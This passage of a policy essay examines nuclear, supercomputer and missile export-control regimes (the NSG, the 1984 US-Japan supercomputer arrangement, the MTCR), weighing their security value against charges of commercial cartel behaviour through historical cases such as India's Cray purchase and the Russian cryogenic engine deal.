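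In the same year, members made full-scope safeguards a condition for supplying trigger-list goods and began notifying one another of refused licences, according to *Non-proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025). These notices support the group's no-undercut rule.

The NSG tightened its rules for enrichment and reprocessing exports in 2011. The buyer must now have signed an additional protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors more information and access to more sites so they can look for undeclared activities. Brazil, a member of the NSG, has long refused to sign one. It argues that states without nuclear weapons should not take on new burdens while the nuclear powers neglect disarmament. The guidelines accept a regional inspection agreement instead, and Brazil and Argentina have one.

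### Two sales that the group wanted to stop

In June 1975, while the London talks were under way, West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight power reactors, plus an enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant. The American company Westinghouse was already building a reactor in Brazil, but American policy prevented it from offering enrichment or reprocessing plants. The West German offer was attractive because it included them. Washington objected, and many West Germans suspected that it was defending Westinghouse's business.

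West Germany kept the contract, required Brazil to accept inspections of everything it supplied, and announced in 1977 that it would sell no more reprocessing plants. Brazil completed only one of the eight reactors. Its armed forces meanwhile developed enrichment in a separate programme that inspectors could not visit. Full-scope safeguards would have covered that programme too, but in 1975 no supplier could have insisted on them without losing the order to a less demanding competitor.

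In 1974 a French company agreed to build Pakistan a reprocessing plant, and Pakistan accepted inspections of it. In August 1976 the United States pressed France to abandon the project. France hesitated for two years, then proposed a modified plant whose plutonium would come out mixed with uranium. Pakistan refused, and the deal collapsed in 1978.

French industry lost a large order, and no other member of the group took it. But by then Pakistan was working on enrichment. The metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan had brought home centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, and Pakistani agents bought components from European firms, often ones that no control list yet covered. The group's rules had kept Pakistan from buying a complete reprocessing plant, but it could still buy the parts for an enrichment plant, and it had a bomb by the late 1980s.

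Under a common rule, no exporter can win a reactor contract by offering weaker inspections or by adding a reprocessing plant to the deal, as West Germany did with Brazil. Exporters can still compete on price, finance and engineering.

### Gheorghe's theory of the nuclear market

In Gheorghe's account, a supplier cartel works only if the great powers behind it can cooperate. She therefore expects controls to be strongest when one great power dominates and weakest when several compete intensely.

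To test the theory, Gheorghe identified the supplier of every research reactor, power reactor, and enrichment or reprocessing plant in the world, about 1,700 facilities. She worked in eight languages and drew on twenty archives. She divides her count of nuclear-armed states into three periods.

| Period | Great powers | Change in nuclear-armed states |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1974 | Two, intense rivalry | Seven gained |
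| 1975–1990 | Two, milder rivalry | Two gained |
| 1991–2014 | One | One gained, one gave up its weapons |

She also finds that sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell sharply after 1975. Soon afterwards, the number of states seeking nuclear weapons, or the ability to build them quickly, stopped growing and then declined.

The totals make the change in 1975 look bigger than it was. By Gheorghe's own account, the market contributed to every nuclear programme except the American and British ones. Excluding those two countries, five states acquired nuclear weapons in the first thirty years, or one every six years. Two more did so in the next sixteen, or one every eight, counting South Africa, which later disarmed. The clear break comes after 1991, but the Cold War ended around the same time as the group adopted full-scope safeguards.

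Her case studies explain more than the totals. In 1955, as the Americans were arranging to build India a reactor, the head of India's atomic programme, Homi Bhabha, accepted an invitation to Moscow and let the Americans worry about what the Soviets might offer. India also told Britain just enough about its talks with France to get a better British design and more Indian control. It refused IAEA inspections and relied on looser arrangements with each supplier. Romania used the same tactics in the 1960s, and Canada put together a package so generous that the head of Canada's reactor company asked, "Are we that desperate?!"

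South Korea started later and was less successful. In the early 1970s it sought a reprocessing plant from France and heavy-water reactors from Canada, and American analysts thought it could have a bomb within ten years. The United States persuaded France to withdraw in return for compensation. Canada threatened to withhold its reactors, and the United States threatened to stop funding the reactors it had already sold to South Korea. Seoul began to back down in January 1976.

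The NSG adopted its guidelines that month, so they can hardly have been decisive. South Korea depended on the United States for its defence and reactor finance, which gave Washington unusual power over it. The French compensation also shows how much a supplier could expect for giving up a sale.

Romania is an awkward case for the theory because France, a founding member of the group, still used weaker safeguards to win business there. In 1978, two years after France accepted the guidelines, a French company sold Romania "hot cells", shielded chambers in which technicians can extract plutonium from used fuel. It won the order with a lower price and less intrusive inspections than its American competitor. Romanian scientists extracted plutonium in 1985, though this was only a small step towards a weapon.

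Gheorghe's book *Market of Doom* adds Brazil and Iraq to the latecomers that faced disciplined suppliers. Neither fits perfectly, since Brazil obtained its West German contract after the London talks began, and Iraq's foreign purchases prompted the dual-use list.

### Whether supply restraint slowed weapons programmes

In *Article Review 136*, Bryan Early (2020), a political scientist who studies trade controls, thinks that the growth of the nonproliferation system explains the trend more easily than the number of great powers. He points to the NPT, nuclear-weapon-free zones, the test ban treaty and a United Nations requirement that all states adopt export controls. He also suggests that suppliers learned from India's test what was unsafe to sell. If so, they might remain careful even when the great powers quarrel. Gheorghe predicts that competition among several great powers would bring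 renewed proliferation, but her data end in 2014 and cannot be used to test this.

Other research supports her narrower claim that supply matters. Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* found that states which received sensitive nuclear assistance were more likely to build weapons, as were those with greater industrial capacity of their own. But governments that want a bomb are also the most likely to seek such assistance, so the comparison may exaggerate its effect. A companion article, *Exporting the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009), attributes decisions to provide such help mainly to the supplier's strategic position. This counts against Gheorghe's account, which puts the pursuit of market share first.

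Scholars disagree about whether selling ordinary reactors helps spread nuclear weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann argued in *Atomic Assistance* (2012) that civilian help makes weapons programmes more likely. Nicholas Miller argued in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that a civilian programme gives a country useful skills, but also makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect and gives foreign suppliers something to cut off. South Korea's retreat fits Miller's argument well. If he is right, selling reactors under safeguards is sensible as well as profitable.

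Centrifuges give the most serious reason to doubt that supplier restraint works. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp examined centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that almost any state could build the basic 1960s design without foreign help or controlled materials. Pakistan had help, but Kemp's history suggests that a patient government might not need it. Together, these studies suggest that restraint delayed several programmes and probably helped end a few, especially where the buyer also depended on the United States. They give little reason to think that restraint could stop a determined government indefinitely.

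### The cartel charge

Developing states have long called the NSG a cartel. Many of them belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly poorer countries that avoided taking sides in the Cold War. They point out that Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives them a right to peaceful technology "without discrimination", and that the NSG is a self-selected club that adds conditions the treaty does not contain. Maletta and colleagues record that these states want agreements negotiated by all countries.

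The complaint in South Asia is sharper because India and Pakistan never accepted the treaty's division between those who may have nuclear weapons and those who may not. Indian officials in the 1950s already saw IAEA safeguards as a way for the haves to keep down the have-nots. After India's 1998 nuclear tests, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister and soon to be foreign minister, published "Against Nuclear Apartheid" in *Foreign Affairs*, asking why India should give up a source of power that the five recognised nuclear states still relied on. Pakistan objects that the group bends its rules for India.

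China, itself an NSG member, has taken the wider grievance to the United Nations, where it has sponsored a series of General Assembly resolutions against "undue" restrictions on technology for peaceful use. Support grew from 78 votes in 2021 to 94 in 2022, and the UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2024) passed by 105 votes to 53, with 24 abstentions. SIPRI (2024) notes that three other NSG members, Russia, Kazakhstan and South Africa, have supported all three resolutions, and that Brazil voted in favour in 2024 as its term as NSG chair was ending.

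The votes are an imperfect measure of how governments feel about nuclear exports. Many governments see the resolutions as China's answer to American restrictions on chips, and SIPRI thinks national controls and sanctions may be a bigger problem for developing states than the supplier groups are. The Assembly adopted a fourth resolution in December 2026. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman presented it as a response to the technological gap between rich and poor countries, which is widening as AI advances, according to the state news agency Xinhua (万 and 曹, 2026, *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向*).

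NSG members reply that their rules enable trade. A government is more willing to export a reactor when it knows what inspections will follow, and the group publishes its guidelines and lists, so buyers can read the conditions in advance. The group says it has refused listed goods to few NPT parties, and that almost all refusals concerned states with uninspected nuclear programmes. The United States adds that Article IV gives no unconditional right to any particular technology. France took a middle position in 2004, arguing that the right covers non-sensitive goods and that some NSG rules on these might be too strict.

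Outsiders cannot check the claim about refusals because the NSG publishes no licensing data. The European Union publishes some. In 2022 its members refused 813 licences for dual-use goods of every kind, for sales worth 0.04 per cent of the value of all goods exported from the Union. That percentage is small partly because the export total includes ordinary goods such as cars and food. It also omits sales that companies never pursued because they expected a refusal.

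Studies of why civilian nuclear projects fail provide better evidence. Maletta and colleagues report that these studies mostly attribute the failures to domestic politics, economics and shocks such as reactor accidents, and seldom mention export controls. Members also cite research showing that countries with export controls trade more in advanced technology, but this may be because countries that already trade heavily in it have more reason to adopt controls.

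The reactor market does not look much like one run by a cartel. The NSG has grown from seven members to 48, and has admitted Argentina, Brazil, China and South Africa, all of which could have sold sensitive technology outside the group. South Korea could not buy a reprocessing plant in the 1970s. It later joined the NSG, and in 2009 it beat French and American competitors to an order for four reactors in the United Arab Emirates.

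The cartel charge is more plausible for enrichment. A handful of companies in Russia, Western Europe and China enrich most of the world's reactor fuel, and a rule against selling enrichment plants to countries that do not already have them protects their business. The rule resembles the limits on new power plants that Yandle described, which favoured the owners of old ones. But it also keeps bomb-making equipment scarce, so its commercial benefit does not prove that profit was its purpose.

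### The exception for India

In September 2008 the NSG exempted India from the requirement for full-scope safeguards. The United States had asked for the exemption after agreeing in 2005 on civilian nuclear cooperation with India. India promised to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to the IAEA, to continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests, and not to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology to states that lacked it. The other eight reactors and its weapons facilities remained closed to inspectors. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand resisted the exemption but gave way under heavy American pressure.

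Supporters could say that inspectors would see more of India's industry, and that a capable exporter had promised to follow the group's rules. But NPT members had given up the bomb in exchange for peaceful trade, and India got that trade while keeping its bombs. Importing uranium could also let India use more of its own scarce supply for weapons. Pakistan, which had tested in the same month as India in 1998, received no exemption. The group's members had a security reason for treating the two differently, because Khan's network had sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Yet Israel, which also stayed outside the treaty, received no exemption either.

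Commercial interest played some part, since American companies lobbied for the exception in the hope of selling reactors. But a 2010 Indian law made suppliers potentially liable for accidents, and more than a decade later American firms had not built a single reactor in India, while Russia continued to build several. The exception also did not oblige anyone to sell to India. Australia agreed to supply uranium only in July 2026, after a twelve-year wait. *Australia Finally Agrees to Sell Uranium to India After 12 Years* (Dutta, 2026) connects the wait with exporters' caution about a country outside the NPT.

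The main motive was most likely strategic, as Washington wanted India as a partner against a rising China. This is a problem for Gheorghe's theory, in which the great powers restrain greedy suppliers. In 2008 the United States was at the height of its influence over the group and used that influence to weaken the group's most important rule.

### China's reactors in Pakistan

Before China joined the NSG in 2004, it had helped Pakistan build one power reactor at Chashma and contracted to supply a second. It then supplied two more at the same site and two much larger ones near Karachi, which started up in 2021 and 2022. Pakistan does not accept full-scope safeguards. China argued that its earlier agreements with Pakistan covered the later sales. The United States disagreed, but the group cannot punish its members.

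IAEA inspectors monitor these reactors, as they do the imported ones in India, so in practice Pakistan obtained from one supplier roughly what India had obtained by consensus. Gheorghe regards the sales as evidence that China is undermining the group, and they fit her forecast that great-power rivalry will loosen its rules. The sales are hard to reconcile with a cartel of established exporters, since the other members failed to stop a newcomer from expanding its business. For China, Pakistan was an ally against India and the first foreign customer for its newest large reactor.

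### The dispute over Indian membership

India applied to join the NSG in May 2016, and Pakistan applied within days. New members need the consent of every existing one. The United States and Russia support India, while China insists that candidates first join the NPT. Gheorghe reports that China has favoured admitting Pakistan but not India. India was still collecting endorsements in 2026. That year, Slovakia reaffirmed what its joint statement with India called a "constructive approach" to India's membership, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*.

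India and Pakistan have both told the IAEA that they will follow the NSG's guidelines anyway. India can also buy reactors and fuel under its exemption, so it loses little trade by staying outside the group. Membership would give India a say in future rules and a veto over later applicants, including Pakistan.

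## The United States-Japan supercomputer arrangement

India had an earlier dispute with a club of only two members. In 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to coordinate their exports of supercomputers, the fastest machines of their day, which could cost tens of millions of dollars each. The American company Cray Research had introduced its first in the mid-1970s, and Japanese firms caught up in the early 1980s. No other country was a serious producer. COCOM already restricted sales to communist states, so the arrangement mainly covered sales to other countries, especially those whose governments might use a supercomputer to design nuclear weapons or missiles. The arrangement is the closest precedent for a club of states that controls compute.

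For seven years the arrangement was informal. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) reports that the two governments coordinated sales of about ten named machines. The Commerce Department told the few American makers case by case what safeguards a sale required, and the makers came to think its decisions were arbitrary. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998) adds that the American makers accused the Japanese government of lax enforcement that let Japanese firms sell in markets closed to Americans.

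### The terms of 1991

By late 1990 several European firms seemed ready to start making supercomputers, and nothing obliged them to follow the arrangement. American and Japanese officials renegotiated it between March and June 1991. The White House announced the result in *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls* (Fitzwater, 1991).

The new terms replaced the list of named machines with a threshold, defining a supercomputer as any computer rated above 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Officials calculated the rating from the hardware, mainly the speed and number of its processors and the length of the numbers they handled, without having to run the machine. Current American rules rate AI chips in a similar way, by total processing performance (TPP).

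Each government had 30 days to review the other's licence applications. If the buyer's country posed a security or proliferation concern, for example because it had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the two governments would consult before every sale. Fitzwater mentioned no veto, but the consultations worked much like a no-undercut rule. The two governments also planned to ask European countries with emerging suppliers to cooperate, which made sense for both security and trade.

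Safeguards came in five levels. The United States and Japan required no safeguards from each other and very little from close allies such as Britain and France. Buyers in countries such as South Korea and Sweden needed a security plan, and buyers in some other countries also needed a certificate from their own government. Officials would generally refuse sales to the most restricted countries, such as Iran. The safeguards could include round-the-clock surveillance, software that recorded what the computer was doing, and limits on who could use it. *Between a Rock and a Hard-Drive* (Arquilla 1996) describes a strict version in which the manufacturer's American technicians ran the machine in a secure building and gave the customer only the results.

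### From 195 to 7,000 MTOPS

The limit of 195 soon covered workstations, the powerful desktop computers that engineers used, which nobody had thought of as supercomputers. Their makers now faced the strictest rules. When President Clinton visited one of these companies, Silicon Graphics, in early 1993, an employee challenged him to raise the limit because the company's workstations now exceeded it.

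That September the administration proposed a new limit of 2,000 MTOPS. Accounts of what happened next differ. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, write that the United States adopted 2,000 on its own and that Japan protested and went only to 1,500. Johnston also treats 2,000 as an American decision, but credits the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency with lowering it to 1,500 in February 1994. Goodman and colleagues, who wrote closest to the events, describe 2,000 as an American goal in talks that ended in December 1993 with agreement on 1,500. The Commerce Department put that figure into its regulations the following February. Goodman and colleagues' account is the most convincing, because American makers still needed approval for machines of 1,500 MTOPS or more in 1995. Japanese resistance and pressure from the American arms control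 agency may both have kept the number down.

The Commerce and Defense Departments sponsored the study by Goodman and colleagues to give the next limit a firmer basis. The researchers first estimated the level of computing power below which governments could not practically control the spread of computers. Their estimate was 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995, rising to about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997. They then looked for military tasks that needed more power than that and found a group starting at about 7,000. A limit just below 7,000 would therefore open up few military tasks beyond those any buyer could already perform, and governments could enforce it for a year or so.

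In October 1995 Clinton announced a system that sorted countries into four groups according to their record on proliferation, their relations with the United States and the risk that they would pass supercomputers on. American officials revived this approach for AI chips in 2025.

| Group | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia | No limit |
| 2 | South Korea, Poland, South Africa, South America | Licence above 10,000 MTOPS; possible on-site safeguards above 20,000 |
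| 3 | Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel | Licence above 2,000 for military and weapons-related users, and above 7,000 for everyone; possible extra safeguards above 10,000 |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea | No sales |

For computers rated between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, the exporter decided whether a customer in the third group was civilian. Arquilla notes that the United States had not consulted Japan before the announcement, although the 1984 agreement required Japan's assent, and that Japan had still not agreed when he wrote. The Stanford study, *Building on the Basics*, later formed much of the basis for a renegotiated agreement.

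### Why the limits kept going out of date

Traditional supercomputers were easy to control because they were large and rare, and needed regular visits from the maker's engineers, who could see where the machines were and what customers were doing with them. Ordinary microprocessors had none of these features. Companies made them by the hundred thousand for workstations and personal computers, and by 1995 a single-processor workstation could match a single-processor Cray of the late 1980s.

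Computer makers also began to put several processors in one cabinet. Silicon Graphics was the first workstation company to do this, in 1988, and all of its competitors had followed by 1995. In March 1994 one of its models cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with eighteen. A customer could buy a small version below the export limit and add processor boards later without the maker's help. Dealers sold thousands of these machines, so no company knew exactly where they all were or how powerful they had become. According to Johnston, Chinese customers bought computers rated at about 1,900 MTOPS and then added boards to take them well past the limit of 2,000.

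Another method was to connect separate computers into a cluster. Goodman and colleagues warned against treating a cluster as equal to a single machine with the same total rating. Clusters worked well on problems that split into independent parts, but did badly on weather prediction, where the processors have to exchange results constantly. The speed of this exchange had little effect on an MTOPS rating.

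In 1991, the year the 195 MTOPS limit took effect, an appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* already called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete. Goodman and colleagues estimated that a new multiprocessor machine became uncontrollable about two years after it first shipped, and recommended annual reviews. The limit for civilian buyers in the third group rose to 12,300 MTOPS in 2000, 85,000 in 2001 and 190,000 in 2002. Counting from the 1991 limit, that is a doubling about every thirteen months. By 2004 new desktop computers were rated at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many would have needed a licence for export to Russia under the 1995 rules.

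On-site safeguards had also depended on there being few machines to watch. In February 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister announced that Chelyabinsk-70, a nuclear weapons laboratory, had acquired Silicon Graphics computers of about 4,500 MTOPS, more than twice the limit for a military user. The company said Russian officials had told it the computers were for environmental science, though the laboratory's website mentioned its work on nuclear explosives. By then China had at least 47 American supercomputers. Congress responded in November 1997 with a law that gave five government agencies ten days to object to any sale above 2,000 MTOPS to the third group, and required the Commerce Department to inspect the machines afterwards. In January 1998 the Republican majority on a Senate subcommittee complained that American officials had not checked any of the supercomputers sold to China, before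 or after the sale.

### What a supercomputer adds to a weapons programme

A country does not need a supercomputer to build its first atomic bomb. American scientists designed theirs with slide rules, as McLoughlin and Fergusson point out. By 1995 Goodman and colleagues had concluded that governments could no longer control the computing power needed to design a nuclear weapon that would explode. They thought the traditional reasons for the controls, nuclear design and codebreaking, no longer justified them.

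Supercomputers were more useful for improving existing weapons than for developing a first one. A simulated explosion can replace some real tests, but the simulation needs data from earlier tests, which only a few countries have. Russia and China had plenty, while India had exploded one device, in 1974. A faster computer could help countries with test data make smaller warheads and conceal the work.

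McLoughlin and Fergusson collected estimates showing that military computing needs varied widely. Engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, on a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS. Developing some sensors for detecting submarines took 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS, nuclear blast simulation roughly 10,000 to 21,000, and three-dimensional modelling for nuclear weapons 46,000 to 76,000. The limit of 7,000 therefore did not prevent some important military work, but it covered the machines a nuclear power would most want for refining its warheads.

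This gives the arrangement a credible security purpose, though narrower than its defenders often claimed. American officials disagreed about its value. In 1995 the Defense Department wanted to relax the limits, while the arms control agency and the Energy Department, which was responsible for nuclear weapons, wanted to keep them.

### Commercial motives

American manufacturers campaigned for years to loosen the controls, which is evidence against the view that the controls were there to protect them. The Council on Competitiveness, which favoured freer trade, estimated in 1994 that American companies were losing $640 million in sales and 12,240 jobs because of the remaining controls on powerful computers. Arquilla thought it extremely unlikely that the industry had bought the relaxation of 1995. Computer companies and their trade associations gave only $720,000 in the 1994 congressional elections,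 compared with $15.5 million from agriculture. But donations are only one form of influence, and he accepted that Clinton might have been seeking Silicon Valley's support before the 1996 election.

The two members practised plenty of protectionism against each other. The United States was not satisfied with Japan's 1987 procurement procedures, and in June 1990 it secured better access to Japanese government purchases. Under the U.S. Trade Representative's *Japan Supercomputer Procurement Agreement* (1990), Japanese agencies had to announce their requirements in advance, test competing machines on the same workload and treat foreign bidders equally.

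The US government was less open to Japanese supercomputers at home. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, wanted to buy one from the Japanese company NEC. Clemmitt reports in *Livermore's Purchase Of Japanese Supercomputer Is Blocked* that members of Congress feared the sale would hurt American makers and give NEC access to the laboratory's software expertise. A Senate panel approved wording that would have allowed the purchase, but the final budget bill for 1991 permitted only "an open competition" at an unspecified time. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology had also tried to buy an NEC machine in 1987.

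These disputes show that each country wanted to shelter its own supercomputer industry, but not that the export arrangement was a means of doing so. Members of a market-dividing cartel usually leave one another's home customers alone, whereas the Americans were demanding a larger share of the Japanese market. This protectionism hurt the other member's companies, not the Indian or Chinese buyers whom the arrangement restricted.

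A State Department memo of July 1995 looks more incriminating. In it, officials proposed ending the agreement unless Japan accepted a higher limit. They added that if the new limit was so high that "the U.S. holds a near monopoly in the marketplace", they should consider whether to continue the controls. The memo is quoted here from *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers* (1995), a Yomiuri Shimbun article by an opponent of decontrol who obtained a copy.

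The officials were probably thinking of the market above the new limit, though their words can sound like a plan to drop a partner and keep the market. The same article describes Japanese supercomputers as competing only with the slowest American models. If the limit rose far enough, almost no Japanese machines would be left to control, and an agreement that kept two sellers from undercutting each other would have little point. The American monopoly would have come from faster computers, not from the agreement. The threat to Japan does suggest a commercial motive, but the aim was to sell more computers, while a cartel tries to restrict supply. Still, a few phrases picked by an opponent can't settle what the officials intended.

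Goodman and colleagues come closer to the logic of raising rivals' costs. They recommended that the United States "cultivate comparative advantage" by giving American users new machines well before foreigners could get them. They also thought the country would benefit from making potential adversaries spend more money, time and effort on computing. They had military adversaries in mind, but the delay would also hold back those countries' civilian engineers, who used supercomputers to design cars and look for oil.

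### India's Cray and the PARAM computers

In the mid-1980s India wanted at least two American supercomputers to forecast the monsoon. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* describes a year of deadlock over safeguards before the two governments tentatively agreed in December 1986 on the sale of one for $15 million. In the Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A* (1987), a record from the upper house of India's parliament, a minister said that Washington would release the Cray XMP-14 but not the more powerful XMP-24 that India had wanted. He said the smaller machine used identical processors and met India's needs.

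NCMRWF, the national weather forecasting centre that received the computer, dedicated it on 25 March 1989. The computer stayed under direct American security until 1994, according to Martin and Raghuram's *Fray over Cray*. Most Indian scientists could not use it. *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021) recounts that when critics in the United States worried about Indian weapons research, Cray officials pointed to Indian press complaints that "American highhandedness" had kept aeronautical engineers off the machine. The safeguards seem to have worked, but they also prevented civilian research unrelated to weapons.

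In 1990 Cray applied to sell India another supercomputer. American agencies reviewed the application for years, and the deal collapsed in 1993. By then India had its own supercomputer, the PARAM 8600, which its Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) had introduced in 1992. Goodman and colleagues call it the first supercomputer developed in a third-world country. It combined 64 processors and had a theoretical peak of 1.5 billion calculations a second.

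C-DAC did this without relying on an Indian chip industry. It used the i860, a commercial processor from the American company Intel, and transputers, British chips with built-in links for connecting them to one another. Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994), in *High-Performance Computing*, explain that such chips were widely available outside the COCOM countries and that a suitcase could hold hundreds. Software was harder, and C-DAC employed more than a hundred people to write it. Another Indian laboratory built a parallel computer called Flosolver. Its chief designer said it could match the weather centre's Cray for 5 million rupees instead of 200 million, according to Down To Earth's *Superdoopercomputer at cutprice* (1994).

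An official of the US Chamber of Commerce called the failed Cray sale "a horror story" in which American caution had created a competitor. Supporters of the controls answered that the delay had slowed India's secret nuclear weapons work, and that India would not have built its own machine if it could have bought an equivalent one elsewhere. Nobody has shown how much the delay affected the weapons programme. India's efforts began before the dispute over the second Cray, since Indian engineers had built a four-processor computer in 1986. Goodman and colleagues attribute the more serious projects of the late 1980s to the high price of foreign supercomputers and the conditions attached to them.

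Arquilla reports that by the mid-1990s India's own computers had reached about 3,000 MTOPS, while Russia's and China's had reached about 1,500. He takes India's lead as confirmation that refusing to sell can encourage a country to build its own. But Russia and China, with half India's rating, had faced tighter controls for decades. The Soviet government had forbidden its computer designers to use Western components, and the Russian industry lost most of its funding when the economy collapsed. China had scattered its projects across at least a dozen institutes. American restrictions gave all three countries a reason to build their own machines, but India had been freer to buy the parts. The ratings are also theoretical and are a poor guide to how well the computers ran real programs.

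By 1995 the best workstation-type machines from American companies had overtaken the computers of all three countries. India had nevertheless become an exporter. More than thirty PARAM systems had been installed, some of them in Canada, France, Germany, Russia and Britain. That October the United States still put India in the third group, alongside Russia and China. Cray returned to the Indian market a year later under the looser limits. Ahmed's *C-Dac, Cray Vie For Computer Deal* reported that Cray was soon bidding against C-DAC to supply the weather centre's next computer.

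## The Missile Technology Control Regime

While India was waiting for its second Cray, its space agency was in a similar dispute over rocket engines it had agreed to buy from the Soviet Union in January 1991. The United States wanted to stop the sale because the sale broke the guidelines of another supplier group, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). Neither India nor the Soviet Union was a member.

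The regime grew out of a directive President Reagan signed in November 1982, which told American officials to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union was selling Scud missiles to Arab states. Israel, Libya, South Korea, Taiwan and India were developing their own rockets with parts and know-how from industrial countries. The American arms control agency had warned in 1980 that a buyer could acquire US missile technology "component by component" through ordinary commercial licences. The United States, Canada, Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Japan announced the regime in April 1987, after more than four years of negotiations, which Richard Speier, a Pentagon official who took part, describes in *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (Speier 1995).

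The regime now has 35 members and, like the other groups, is not based on a treaty. *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (Bowen, 1997) reports that the founders wanted to prevent any member from gaining a commercial advantage over the others. This is one reason members tell one another which licences they have refused.

### The 300-kilometre line

The regime's main test is whether a missile or other unmanned craft can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. The founders chose 500 kilograms as the minimum weight of a simple nuclear warhead. They chose 300 kilometres as a strategic distance in the smallest regions where countries might use such missiles, mainly the Middle East. A missile flies farther with a lighter load, so officials have to consider how far it could fly with other loads, as well as the range its maker advertises. In 1993 the members extended the rules to missiles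 for chemical and biological weapons.

Anything that passes the test is in Category I, together with its main parts, such as rocket stages, engines and guidance sets. Under the MTCR guidelines, these items face a strong presumption of denial "regardless of their purpose", and members may sell them only on rare occasions. For each sale, the buyer's government must give a binding promise not to modify, copy or resell the item, and the seller's government must take responsibility for how the buyer uses it. Members may not sell factories for making Category I items, and they must control design and production know-how as strictly as the equipment. Category II covers less sensitive goods, such as propellants, structural materials and flight instruments, which each government licenses case by case.

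The rules do not cover manned aircraft, although a fighter-bomber can carry a nuclear weapon much farther than 300 kilometres. American officials gave two reasons for this when they announced the regime. They said that missiles were faster and gave less warning, and that nobody could impose comparable controls on aircraft, which had been sold for decades in a market worth tens of billions of dollars a year. The founders rarely exported missiles but earned a great deal from aircraft, so the regime cost them little, at least until drones became popular.

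### Why a space rocket is nearly a missile

A satellite in low orbit travels at about 7.8 kilometres a second. To hit a target 10,000 kilometres away, a missile has to release its warhead at about 7.2 kilometres a second. A country that can launch satellites therefore has roughly the engines, stages and guidance it would need for an intercontinental missile, though it would still have to build a warhead that could survive the heat of re-entry. India's Agni missile, for example, tested in 1989, used a first stage from an Indian satellite launcher.

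American intelligence analysts estimated in 1995 that converting a space rocket into an intercontinental missile would be "roughly as challenging" as developing the missile directly. Congressional auditors objected that the estimate presented such assumptions as facts.

The other founders took some 18 months to accept that the rules must cover space rockets, because this meant controlling civilian goods as well as weapons, which could damage joint space projects and relations with developing countries. To reassure such countries, the guidelines include a promise not to impede national space programmes as long as these could not contribute to delivery systems for weapons of mass destruction. But almost any satellite launcher could contribute to such a system, so the promise offers little to a country still trying to build its first launcher.

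### The cryogenic engine dispute

India needed a cryogenic engine for the upper stage of the GSLV, a rocket it was developing to put heavy communications satellites into high orbit. Cryogenic engines burn liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, and get more thrust from each kilogram of propellant than other chemical engines. According to Brian Harvey's book *Russia in Space*, quoted in Sanskriti Magazine, talks with Japan failed, and India could not afford the engines offered by the American company General Dynamics and Europe's Arianespace. The Soviet Union then offered two engines and the technology to make more, for $200 million.

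The General Dynamics bid suggests that at least one American company saw no great danger in selling India such an engine. However, the bid does not show that the US government would have licensed the export, and Harvey mentions technology transfer only in connection with the Soviet offer.

The Soviet Union collapsed before its space export agency, Glavkosmos, completed the contract, which Russia inherited. On 11 May 1992 the United States imposed sanctions on Glavkosmos and the Indian Space Research Organisation. For two years neither could buy licensed American goods, sell anything to the United States or win American government contracts. The State Department's *US Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups* (1992) said that all the regime's members considered the deal inconsistent with the guidelines, and that ending the deal could lead to a waiver.

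The penalties came from American law, since the regime has no penalties of its own. Scherr (1992), in *Missile Technology Sale Draws US Sanctions*, explained that the law applied when a supplier outside the regime helped another outside country to build missiles. An American official did not know whether any other member would also impose sanctions.

Washington also promised Russia access to the commercial satellite launch market, and a part in building a space station, if it followed the regime's rules. In July 1993 the head of the Russian Space Agency, Yuri Koptev, announced that Russia would comply. It would sell India finished engines but no more technology. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Up in Arms About Cancellation of Rocket Deal* reported that the speaker of the Russian parliament called scrapping the contract "a national disgrace". Glavkosmos claimed to have handed over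 80 per cent of the technology already and said the Indians were "ready to produce". An American diplomatic source replied that the Indians could not finish an engine without the rest of the technology.

FlightGlobal lists seven engines fit for flight and two mock-ups for ground tests under the new deal. This accounts for both the figure in The Moscow Times, which reported four engines with an option on three more, and the total of up to nine given by the Wisconsin Project, which tracks arms exports.

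The American source was right about the missing technology. India first flew the GSLV in 2001 with a Russian engine. Its own cryogenic engine failed in 2010 and worked in January 2014, more than twenty years after Russia withdrew the technology. The dispute was only one cause of the delay. According to The Wire, India had begun its own programme in 1986 and then set it aside in favour of the Soviet partnership.

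### Whether the aim was commercial

A group of 60 scientists, many of them American, argued in 1993 that cryogenic engines were of no military use to India. Liquid hydrogen has to be kept extremely cold, so a missile could not be kept fuelled and ready to launch. No country had used a liquid-hydrogen engine in a ballistic missile. The group put the fuelling time at up to three months, which is hard to believe, but even The Wire's estimate of days would be much too slow in a war.

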